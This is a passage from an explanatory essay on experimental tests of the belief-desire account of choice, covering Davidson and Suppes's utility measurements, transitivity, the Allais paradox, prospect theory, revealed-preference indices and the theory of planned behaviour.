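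Subject 1's choices show what the theory adds to the rule of choosing the option with the higher average payoff. Suppose he can either lose 4¢ or win $x$ with the first option, and win either 6¢ or 11¢ with the second. The second option averages 8.5¢, so the average-payoff rule favours the first only when $x$ is more than 21¢. On Subject 1's own scale, losing 4¢ has a utility of −1, winning 6¢ has a utility of 1 and winning 11¢ has a utility of about 3. The second option's utilities therefore add up to about 4, and the first matches it when $x$ has a utility of 5. That amount is $g$, which for him lies between 14¢ and 18¢. At 18¢, 19¢ and 20¢, the theory predicts that he will take the first option, while the average-payoff rule predicts that he will take the second. He switched between 14¢ and 18¢, as the theory predicted.

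He was fairly typical. Davidson and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 successful subjects had utilities not proportional to the money. They measured four ranges for each subject, and only 20 of the 60 included the amount a money-maximiser would have given.

The score of 15 out of 19 somewhat overstates the theory's success, though. The first step compares a gamble with a sure loss, and someone who enjoys gambling will accept a worse bet there than his utilities warrant. The experimenters suspected this in about a third of the subjects, so they moved $c$ by a cent and measured again until an early check came out right. That check was then part of the fitting for those subjects, leaving three real checks. The experimenters also skipped five further checks that involved a sure outcome. Each measurement relied on earlier ones, so the errors accumulated. Subject 7's $f$, for instance, could have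 been a loss of anything from 7¢ to 18¢, and such a wide range makes a check easier to pass. The person making the offers also knew which choices would confirm the theory.

Even so, the experimenters worked out a subject's wants from some of his choices and used them to predict others, which nobody could do for Jones in his chair. The predictions could fail, and did for four people.

### The chance of one in four

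For the last stage the experimenters made a die that could land on only four sides, each with a different syllable, and tested seven of the 15 successful subjects. In one pair of bets, the first option was to win $d$ if ZEJ came up and get some amount $x$ if it didn't. The second was to lose $c$ if ZEJ came up and win 6¢ if it didn't. If the subject gives ZEJ a probability of $P$, he is indifferent when

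$$3P + (1-P)\,U(x) = -3P + (1-P)$$

$$P = \frac{1 - U(x)}{7 - U(x)}$$

If the balancing amount is a loss of 4¢, then $U(x)$ is −1 and $P$ is 2/8, the true chance. If it is a smaller loss with a utility of −0.5, then $P$ is 1.5/7.5, or 0.2.

How likely someone thinks ZEJ is shouldn't depend on the prizes, so the experimenters repeated the measurement with two other sets of prizes and checked whether the three ranges for $P$ overlapped. They did for five of the seven subjects. The choices of Subject 12, one of the other two, implied a probability of at least 0.41 with one set of prizes and at most 0.35 with another.

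For four of the five who passed, the whole range lay below 0.25, and the midpoints for all five averaged about 0.21. If these figures are right, the students slightly underrated a one-in-four chance, even though the experimenters had told them the die was as fair as a die can be. Assuming that people's beliefs match the true odds would then distort any utilities calculated from their bets. But there were only five students, Mosteller and Nogee's data suggested the opposite, and Davidson and colleagues attached little importance to the figures.

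They measured eight subjects' utilities again a few days to several weeks later. Three of the eight made exactly the same choices as before. The earlier and later ranges overlapped in 42 of 48 comparisons, and four of the six exceptions came from one foreign student who had some trouble with the language. Using wants inferred on one day to predict choices on another requires this kind of stability.

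### Why Davidson gave up experimenting

Davidson ran into a problem with stability in a later experiment with Merrill Carlsmith. Subjects chose between every pair in a small set of alternatives, and repeated the choices over several sessions. The alternatives were too complicated for anyone to remember earlier choices, and nobody received a payoff until the end. Davidson and Carlsmith looked for cycles, in which someone chose a over b, b over c and c over a. These became steadily rarer, and after six sessions every subject was close to perfectly consistent. When they pooled all the sessions and took the alternative a subject chose more often from each pair as the one he really preferred, there were almost no cycles.

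Ramsey's theory describes a person's wants and beliefs at one time, but here choosing had changed later choices, even with no reward or feedback. Davidson concluded that no static theory of this kind could predict accurately. He couldn't construct a formal theory that explained the result, and he gave up his career as an experimental psychologist.

Because the early cycles faded, it was easy to count them as slips rather than as evidence that people have inconsistent preferences. Davidson came to think that anyone who attributes preferences has to explain away a great deal of apparent inconsistency like this. He compared preference with weight. If a balance showed stone a to be heavier than b, b heavier than c and c heavier than a, we would suspect the balance, because measuring weight presupposes that "heavier than" is transitive. He allowed that the case of preference is less extreme, but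 he didn't think anyone could say clearly what should convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, all at the same time. On his view, we can recognise a person's preference only if their attitudes mostly fit together, so no one could identify any preferences in a person whose choices had no pattern at all.

Davidson made a similar point about describing a choice. Suppose a person is offered an apple and a pear, and points to the apple. An observer who records that he chose the apple is already assuming something about what he believes he is pointing at and what he means by pointing. He might think of it as the best apple in the box, or as the largest. Davidson argued that the observer can't find this out without understanding the person's language, and that she can't learn the language without assuming that he is mostly consistent and mostly right.

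If this is correct, experiments can't show that people's beliefs and desires are thoroughly inconsistent, because thoroughly inconsistent people wouldn't have beliefs or desires. Like Dennett's view of belief, this argument would protect the belief-desire account from one kind of refutation, but it would also make passing tests of consistency much weaker evidence for the account.

Davidson concluded from the experiment that we must find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in people. This is plausible, but it allows for occasional failures. In the 1955 experiment, two of the students whose bets fitted no scale of utility would rather have been stapling, and the experimenters still had no difficulty attributing that preference to them. It remains disputed whether an experiment could find that a particular set of preferences is intransitive.

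### Suppes and Lee

Davidson himself once thought so. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, points to the 1957 book in which Davidson, Suppes and Siegel accept that if the predictions fail, one must reject the formal model together with its empirical interpretation, and then revise one or the other. Lee calls their approach "Galilean" because it treats rationality as physicists treat a frictionless plane, as a false but useful simplification to be corrected later. In her view, the Carlsmith result was only a local failure, and the growing consistency even lends some support to transitivity in the longer run. Davidson could have kept the idealisation and accepted that it doesn't fit every decision, but she argues that he instead rescued it by declaring it a condition of having beliefs and desires at all.

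Lee also finds that the old method could hide inconsistency. If someone chose one bet the first time and the other bet the next, Davidson and Suppes would have counted him as indifferent between them. A person who changed his choice because the experimenter reworded the same bet would therefore have passed as consistent. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky could record such changes as reversals of preference, because they assumed their subjects believed the stated odds and so did not need to look for indifference. This is a good objection to the method, but it hardly affects the 1955 results, because those subjects almost always made the same choice when a pair of bets was repeated. Kahneman and Tversky's approach also relies on the assumption about belief that Ramsey's method was meant to avoid.

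Suppes, who had helped to design the experiment, thought that Davidson exaggerated the difference between psychology and physics. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) treats the choice between an apple and a pear as an ordinary problem of experimental design. An experimenter can swap the two fruits to find out whether a man wants the apple or just whatever is on his left. A physicist who thinks that a certain force is moving the particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes. Researchers even study which foods animals prefer, without using language at all. Suppes adds that transitivity is among the most thoroughly investigated matters, which suggests that researchers can say what a failure of it would look like.

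Davidson had foreseen part of this reply. Swapping the fruit helps only if the man sees it as the same choice again, and the experimenter has to assume that he does. Suppes answers that physicists never have a complete theory of their own apparatus either. That seems right, and it explains how experiments on preference can go ahead. But an experimenter who swaps the fruit still relies on the man's other beliefs and desires being fairly ordinary, so Davidson's weaker claim about a background of consistency still holds.

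Suppes also denies that psychology lacks serious laws. His example is a model of how children learn a concept. On each trial, a child who hasn't yet learned it has a probability $c$ of doing so. Until then he answers correctly with probability $p$, and afterwards he is always right. His chance of a correct answer on trial $n$ is therefore

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)(1-c)^{n-1}$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.2, the learner has a 50% chance of being right on the first trial, 60% on the second and 68% on the third. The same two numbers determine how likely his last mistake is to fall on any given trial. The theory itself gives these sharp probabilities, which is what Davidson asked of a serious statistical law. Suppes expected Davidson to reply that the model isn't about beliefs, and pointed out that a child who learns what an isosceles triangle is has acquired beliefs. But the kind of law Davidson thought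 impossible would predict what someone will do from what he believes and wants, and a law about how a child comes to believe something doesn't do that.

### Telling a change of mind from a cycle

People often choose differently when they face the same options again, so a cycle may mean only that someone changed his mind between choices. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), show how to distinguish such changes from cyclic preferences in some cases.

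They imagine a student, Jim, who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking on any one day is therefore transitive, although her choices across the three days look like a cycle.

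Another student, Bob, has an adviser whose choices look more orderly. He picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. Yet no mixture of transitive rankings could produce these figures. He ranks the library above the alumni centre at most 10% of the time, and the coffee shop above the library at most 10% of the time. So at least 80% of the time he must rank the alumni centre above the library and the library above the coffee shop, and he should choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least that often. The general rule is

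$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

where $P_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$. Jim's adviser scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, and passes. Bob's scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7, which is 1.1, and fails.

This weakens the inference that Davidson drew from his pooled data. More often than not, Bob's adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop and the alumni centre over the coffee shop, so counting majorities would make him look completely consistent. The example also partly meets Davidson's challenge, because even frequent changes of mind can't easily explain the adviser's pattern of choices.

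Few people seem to show that pattern. In 1969 Tversky reported intransitive choices among gambles in an experiment with eight people, whom he had picked from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to such choices. Each chose 20 times between every pair of five gambles. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data, six of the eight broke the rule, but only one by a statistically significant margin, with another on the borderline. They then ran a similar experiment on 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices broke the rule significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But both came from the same student, and each had a probability of less than 1% if the student's preferences were transitive, so that student may well have been intransitive.

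The test isn't perfect. In simulations with 20 choices per pair it caught about 77% of violations drawn at random from all the possible ones, and someone who was only mildly intransitive could easily escape it. Nor is it so lenient that everything passes. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied it to another researcher's data on 12 birds, four broke the rule significantly. (Davidson might not have minded, since he denied that creatures without language have beliefs.)

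Breaking the rule doesn't prove that the adviser's preferences were ever intransitive, because the rule assumes that the pair on offer doesn't affect his ranking. If hearing Bob ask "alumni centre or coffee shop?" changed which of them the adviser liked better, he could break the rule and still have a transitive ranking at every moment. Randomising the order of the questions wouldn't exclude this. But a preference that might last no longer than the question wouldn't help predict where he goes for coffee.

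## Choices that should fit together: Allais's lotteries and budget experiments

Besides transitivity, expected utility theory also requires that a person's preference between two options stay the same after a change that affects both equally. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people break this requirement, and this pair is still the best-known evidence against the theory.

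Suppose someone draws one ticket out of a hundred. The table shows what each of four lotteries pays, in the dollar version that textbooks use.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people choose D over C because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

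Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of winning nothing, one million and five million. Preferring A to B requires

$$u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1 + 0.01\,u_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0$$

and preferring D to C requires

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.90\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1$$

These contradict each other, so no utilities fit both choices. In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to prefer one option in each pair to the other. Without that column, A is identical to C and B to D. Economists call the rule that people break here the independence axiom, and the pattern of choices the Allais paradox or the common-consequence effect.

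When Jones stayed in his chair, an observer could save the theory by changing what he supposedly believed about the deadline. That doesn't work here. Let $p$ be the probability that a person gives to ticket 1 and $q$ the probability they give to tickets 2–11. Then

$$EU(A) - EU(B) = EU(C) - EU(D) = p\,(u_1 - u_0) - q\,(u_5 - u_1)$$

If this number is positive, they should take A and C, and if it is negative, they should take B and D. Even if someone distrusts the stated odds, the theory rules out taking A and D unless their beliefs or desires change between the two choices. So the experimenter can test the theory without knowing what anyone wants or how likely they think each ticket is to be drawn.

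### How common the pattern is

Kahneman and Tversky tested a version with smaller prizes, in Israeli pounds, in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of 72 respondents, 82% preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble that had a 1% chance of paying nothing and otherwise paid 2,400 or 2,500. In a second choice, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

They also used a simpler pair of choices. People chose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. This doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility, so anyone who takes the certain 3,000 should also take the 25% chance of it. But 80% took the certain 3,000 and 65% then took the 20% chance of 4,000, a pattern called the common-ratio effect, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026)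 recount in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*.

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 comparisons that Kahneman and Tversky had drawn between pairs of questions came out the same way, although most effects were smaller than in 1979. The exception was one of several comparisons between gains and losses.

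Ruggeri and colleagues also found that expected utility theory could accommodate about 44% of the pairs of answers people gave, and prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, 91%. In a comparison like Allais's, expected utility theory allows two of the four possible pairs, while prospect theory allows those two and the common reversal. If people answered by tossing a coin, 50% of their pairs would therefore fit expected utility theory and 75% would fit prospect theory. So much of prospect theory's 91% comes from ruling out less, but expected utility theory's 44% is lower than random answers would produce.

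The Allais and common-ratio effects appear with some sets of prizes and odds but not others. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023), in *How Common is the Common-Ratio Effect?*, report that the usual Allais pattern appeared in 38 of 81 experimental designs, the opposite pattern in 16 and neither in 27. The common-ratio effect appeared in 85 of 143 designs and its opposite in 15.

### Preference or noise

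Occasional mistakes could produce a common-ratio effect on their own, just as changes of mind can look like a cycle. This could happen in a group whose members all maximise expected utility and prefer the certain 3,000, but sometimes pick the wrong option. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes the options harder to tell apart and mistakes more frequent. On a standard model of such mistakes, if 80% of the group choose the safer option in the original pair, only about 59% will do so in the scaled-down pair, although nobody's preference has changed.

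Mistakes of this kind can push the figure below 50% only if people's preferences differ. Echenique and Tserenjigmid describe a population in which two thirds prefer the safer option in both pairs. These people always choose it when it is certain, but choose at random in the scaled-down pair. The remaining third always choose the riskier option. The safer option then gets 67% of the choices in the original pair and 33% in the other, although nobody's preference has reversed.

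If everyone picks the option they prefer at least half the time, noise of this kind can't make the two percentages differ by more than 50 points. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio questions, the share choosing the safer option fell 45 points, from 80% to 35%, which is just within that limit. In their version of Allais's choices, it fell 65 points, from 82% to 17%, which is too much for such noise to explain, though this result comes from only 72 people.

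In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking people for amounts of money instead of choices. In the example, they would ask what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and what prize, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected utility maximiser gives the same answer to both. Among 900 online participants, they found no systematic difference of the kind the common-ratio effect implies.

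Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise distorts these valuations too. If someone values each extra pound a little less than the last, an upward error in utility raises their valuation by more than an equal downward error lowers it. Noise therefore raises the average valuation, and it may raise one of the two averages more than the other. They prefer to test whether most participants choose the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other. By that standard, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its opposite. In McGranaghan's choice data, each figure is 10%.

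The low figure for McGranaghan's data may partly reflect the experiment's prizes and odds. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated the choices of someone who follows prospect theory exactly, the effect appeared in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds. In most of the others, one option was so much better that this person would choose it in both pairs. But their majority test also has a weakness when applied to a group, since the population with two thirds playing safe would fail it even if nobody's preference reversed.

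The way out is to question the same person many times. For *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 Zurich students make each of 18 choices 11 times, for real money, and timed every answer. Timing helps because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. Suppose that a student chooses option $x$ with frequency $p_x$, and that $F_x(t)$ is the proportion of those choices made within $t$ seconds, with $p_y$ and $F_y(t)$ defined in the same way for option $y$. The data reveal a preference for $x$ if

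$$p_x F_x(t) \ge p_y F_y(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

This means that, within any given time from the start of a round, the student must have chosen $x$ in at least as many rounds as $y$. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that when this condition holds, every model in a very broad class that fits the student's answers and times must give $x$ the higher utility, whatever its assumptions about the noise. They draw no conclusion when the condition fails.

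The method revealed a preference in about 90% of cases. In one common-ratio test, students chose between 16 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs, and then between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21. Across the three common-ratio tests, 9% to 14% of students preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, compared with 52% to 65% when it was not. The Allais pattern was weaker. In two of three tests, the share preferring the riskier option rose from about 35% to a little over 50%, and in the third it hardly changed.

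This is better evidence than group percentages because it shows the reversal in individual people. Some people have preferences that no utilities can fit. But McGranaghan's result suggests that such preferences don't extend to all prizes and odds.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

People can also be inconsistent when they express the same preference in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. One bet had a good chance of a modest prize and the other had a small chance of a larger one. People chose between them and later put a price on each separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the other.

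Suppose a woman chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but values the likely bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. Since she prefers $5 to $3.50, she should prefer the long shot. If her choice and her prices express the same preferences, those preferences are circular.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the odds, so a large prize raises the price. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the size of the prize matters less. If so, people's answers depend partly on how they are asked. Some psychologists have concluded that people construct their preferences when asked.

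Noise could be an explanation here too. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) collected 323 earlier experiments that compared choices with valuations. Under their strictest assumptions, only 20% of the experiments had results that differed significantly from what stable preferences and noisy answers could produce. But most of the experiments reported only group percentages, which are compatible with a wide range of preferences. In newer data that linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, the researchers rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of results.

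The newer data also contradict the usual description of the effect, which is that people are more cautious when choosing than when setting prices. That was true in only about half of the 84 sets, and the opposite was true in the rest. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes tastes and errors both follow bell-shaped distributions, so a failure could mean that this assumption is wrong. If their conclusion is right, though, knowing which bet someone chose still isn't enough to reliably work out what price that person would put on it.

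### Regret

A defender of expected utility theory can argue that the table of Allais's lotteries omits how people feel about winning nothing. A person who takes B and draws ticket 1 wins nothing after turning down a certain million. Someone who takes D and wins nothing would probably have won nothing with the other lottery too. If the first experience is worse, the two outcomes are different and should have different utilities.

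This removes the contradiction. Let nothing have a utility of 0, one million 100 and five million 120. D is then worth 12 and C is worth 11, so the person takes D. If $r$ is the utility of winning nothing after giving up a certain million, B is worth

$$0.10 \times 120 + 0.89 \times 100 + 0.01\,r = 101 + 0.01\,r$$

A is worth 100, so the person takes A if $r$ is below −100. Their regret would have to outweigh the value of winning a million, which is a lot of regret but not an absurd amount.

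The regret explanation is useful only if it makes further predictions. If people choose A to avoid regret, the preference for A should weaken when they choose for a stranger who will never learn what the alternatives were, especially if the choosers themselves won't learn the result. People who say before seeing the lotteries that they expect to feel more regret should also show the pattern more often.

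Without such checks, a defender of the theory could make it fit any set of answers by redescribing the outcomes. The defender could treat an outcome as different whenever the rejected option was different. The million in A would be "a million when B was available" and the million in C would be "a million when D was available". No outcome would then occur in more than one choice, so no two choices could conflict.

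Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* makes a similar objection with a shopping example. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could explain this by saying that they enjoy the grocery bargain more. But if utility includes every impulse and bias that affects a choice, Meacham and Weisberg argue, it becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". It is then trivially true that people maximise it.

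### Mistakes

A different defence is that people who choose A and D have made a mistake they would correct if someone pointed it out. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, chose this pattern when he first saw the lotteries. He then set them out as numbered tickets, as in the table above, and decided that he really preferred C to D. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he described this as correcting an error, though he still felt drawn to his original answer.

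In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether other people react as Savage did. They described rules such as independence in general terms and gave participants a financial incentive to say which ones they wanted their choices to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider. Many participants endorsed the rules, and many changed their choices to comply.

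This suggests that some violations don't express what people want on reflection. How many is less clear, because a person who has just endorsed a rule may revise a choice to look consistent. Lucia and Sprenger (2026) describe detecting when a choice could be improved as a fundamental challenge in judging taxes, bans and other policies meant to correct people's decisions. The defence also does little to help the theory predict behaviour, since nobody normally tells people that they have broken the independence axiom.

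In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless versions of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain, which is $2.50. People misvalued the riskless versions in much the same way as the lotteries. Attitudes to risk couldn't explain the errors with the riskless versions, because the payment was certain. Oprea proposed that much of the behaviour usually attributed to such attitudes comes from the difficulty of working out what an option is worth.

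A belief-desire theorist could accept this quite easily. Someone who pays too much for 10% of $25 has a false belief about how much money that is, not a strange desire for money. Expected utility theory does not allow for such a mistake, because it assumes that people who know the prizes and the odds have also done the arithmetic.

But Oprea's participants may have misunderstood the task. In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reported that 75% of them had made errors on the comprehension questions, and argued that these participants' confused answers produced the result. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of riskless payments did not show the pattern. Oprea answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern remains in that group's mean. This suggests that some careful participants still misvalued the riskless payments,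 but perhaps not most of them. Testing the claim that complexity explains most departures from expected utility theory therefore requires an experiment that participants find easier to understand.

### A different formula

Kahneman and Tversky kept beliefs and desires but changed how they combine. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, usually what they have now, and they multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of its probability. These weights exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones. For a gamble that pays $x$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the value is

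$$V = w(p)\,v(x)$$

In one set of weights that Echenique and Tserenjigmid use in a simulation, certainty has a weight of 1, an 80% chance 0.68, a 25% chance 0.29 and a 20% chance 0.26. If winning 4,000 has a value of 100, their formula gives 3,000 a value of about 79. The common-ratio choices are then as follows.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1 × 79 | **79** |
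| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.68 × 100 | 68 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.29 × 79 | 23 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.26 × 100 | **26** |

The person takes the certain prize and then the riskier gamble, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did. A decision weight is distinct from a belief, because someone can be sure that the chance is 80%, and say so, while giving it a weight of 0.68 when choosing.

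Prospect theory probably isn't the final formula either. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) varied the prizes and odds in tests of both of Allais's effects much more widely than earlier experiments did. They found regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility theory can explain.

### Shopping with changing prices

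Allais's lotteries test a particular formula. Economists use a more general test to check whether any ranking of the options could explain a person's choices. It began with Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on consumers, and it compares what people buy with what they could have bought.

Samuelson assumed that consumers know what they are buying. The test depends on this assumption because, as Guala points out in *Preferences*, people with different preferences can make the same choice if their beliefs also differ. Experimenters therefore use options that leave little room for false beliefs.

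Suppose a woman has 10 to spend on apples and plums each day. On Monday apples cost 2 and plums cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 plums. On Tuesday apples cost 1 and plums cost 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 plums.

| Day | Prices (apples, plums) | What she bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |

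Suppose a shopper buys different baskets of fruit on Monday and Tuesday, when prices differ. On each day, she could have bought the other day's basket and had 2 left to spend on more fruit. If she always wants more fruit and her tastes didn't change overnight, no ranking of baskets fits both purchases, because each basket would have to rank above the other. The full test also looks for cycles among three or more baskets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases contains no such contradiction, some utility function fits all of them.

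Few people are perfectly consistent over many choices, so it helps to measure how badly someone fails. Afriat's efficiency index does this by pretending that the person had less money to spend on the alternatives. Let $p^t$ be the prices on day $t$ and $x^t$ the basket bought. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, the basket $x^t$ counts as strictly preferred to another basket $x^s$ only if

$$e\,(p^t \cdot x^t) > p^t \cdot x^s$$

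The index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. On each day the woman spent 10 and the other basket cost 8, so both comparisons count as long as $10e > 8$. They stop counting when $e$ falls to 0.8, which is her score. She could have had a basket she apparently liked at least as much for 20% less. Someone with no contradictions scores 1.

Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used this index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They gave 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch internet panel 25 budgets each. Participants bought points in two accounts, at prices that changed each time. The computer then picked one account, with equal odds, and paid out only the points in it. The average score was about 0.88, so a typical participant's budgets had to shrink by about 12% before the contradictions disappeared. People with more education and higher incomes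 tended to score better.

Among people with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, Choi and colleagues found that those who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15% to 19% more household wealth. This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that consistent choices make people wealthier. People who pay close attention to money might both choose more consistently and build up more wealth.

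### How easily a random chooser would pass

A good score means little if people choosing at random would get one too. A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects someone who really is inconsistent, and the fruit example has very little. Suppose the woman had picked a point at random along each day's budget line. A third of Monday's possible baskets were also affordable on Tuesday, and a third of Tuesday's were affordable on Monday. She contradicts herself only if she picks a basket affordable on both days each time, and the chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 9. Random shoppers would therefore pass 89% of the time, and only one in 25 would score below 0.8.

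The test's power to detect inconsistent choices depends on how the budgets cross. If prices had stayed the same on Tuesday and the woman had had more money, she could have afforded everything she could afford on Monday. She would then have passed whatever she bought, as long as she spent all her money each day. Real household data often resemble this, because incomes rise while relative prices hardly move, so a family may pass whatever it buys.

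Choi and colleagues gave each participant 25 budgets, which yield 300 pairs of choices to check for consistency. Participants scored 0.88 on average, much higher than the random choosers the researchers simulated, so the score is good evidence of consistency. With only two budgets, most random choosers would score above 0.88.

A participant can choose foolishly and still get a perfect score. Someone who always put everything into the left-hand account would score 1, because a person who cared only about that account would do the same. But when the left-hand account was the more expensive one, they could have bought more points in the other account, with the same 50% chance of being paid. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped. For example, if someone buys 4 points in one account and 2 in the other at prices of 2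 and 1, the mirror image is 2 and 4 at prices of 1 and 2. These are the same figures as in the woman's two days of shopping, so a single choice of this kind now scores 0.8.

### What a violation refutes

Meacham and Weisberg conclude from Allais's choices, preference reversals and similar findings that expected utility theory fails as a psychological theory. They also reject the weaker claim that people approximately maximise expected utility, because rival theories at the same level of abstraction predict choices better. They add that the accurate parts of the weaker claim were already common knowledge, such as that people tend to risk more on something when they are more confident of it.

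They favour the view that "degree of belief" and "utility" are refined versions of the everyday ideas of confidence and desire, and that psychologists have to find out how these combine. They don't conclude that people lack beliefs and desires. The experiments support separating the question of whether people have beliefs and desires from the question of how the two combine. Someone who takes a guaranteed million, and later a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million, plainly wants money and takes account of the odds. Prospect theory explains both choices by what the person values and how likely they think each prize is, with one extra step in between.

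We can't predict whether someone will choose A or B just from the simple law that people do what they believe will get them what they want, because either choice could get them a million. Expected utility theory was meant to supply a way of weighing beliefs and desires against each other. Without an accurate replacement for it, we can use the belief-desire account to explain either choice afterwards, but not to predict which one someone will make.

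Passing these tests wouldn't prove the account either, because consistent choices show only that some set of beliefs and desires would fit a person, not that the person has them. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while keeping all his preferences between options. Someone working back from those preferences would assign him the same utilities and probabilities as before, which would now be wrong.

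A violation would threaten the account itself if someone wanted more money, understood that one option was certain to give them more, and still took the other for no further reason. The closest case here is the participant who spends all 10 on a gamble that was available for 8. Most people who do this probably haven't noticed that the cheaper gamble is equally good. An experimenter could check by telling them so and offering the choice again.

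## Stated intentions and later behaviour: the theory of planned behaviour

Economists and the Stanford experimenters inferred what people want from what they choose. Social psychologists more often ask people about an act beforehand and check later whether they did it. This gives them evidence about wants and beliefs that is separate from the act, which the observer of Jones in his chair didn't have. They can also study ordinary acts this way, such as exercising or going for a medical screening. But the method depends on people's answers, and the first results were discouraging.

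In the early 1930s, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Asians. They called at 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later he wrote to these places, asking whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, say that LaPiere was challenging the assumption that a questionnaire measures someone's attitude, and that the usual reading of his study as proof that attitudes don't guide behaviour is mistaken. His letter also asked about a class of people, whereas the receptionist had two particular guests at the desk with a white companion. Whoever answered the letter may never have met them. The belief-desire account doesn't predict that one person's answer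 about strangers in general will match another person's treatment of this couple.

Later studies had fewer such flaws, but they also found only a weak link between attitudes and behaviour. Allan Wicker reviewed them in 1969 and found that the correlation between the two was rarely above 0.3. He concluded that attitudes probably do not predict behaviour (Armitage and Conner, 2001, *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*).

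The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein answered that researchers had been asking the wrong questions, because an attitude should predict an act only if the measures of both concern the same action, target, context and time. In a study published in 1979, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about birth control and found out two years later whether they had used the pill. The correlation with use rose as the attitude measured became more specific, from 0.08 for attitudes to birth control in general to 0.32 for the pill, 0.53 for using the pill, and 0.57 for using it in the next two years.

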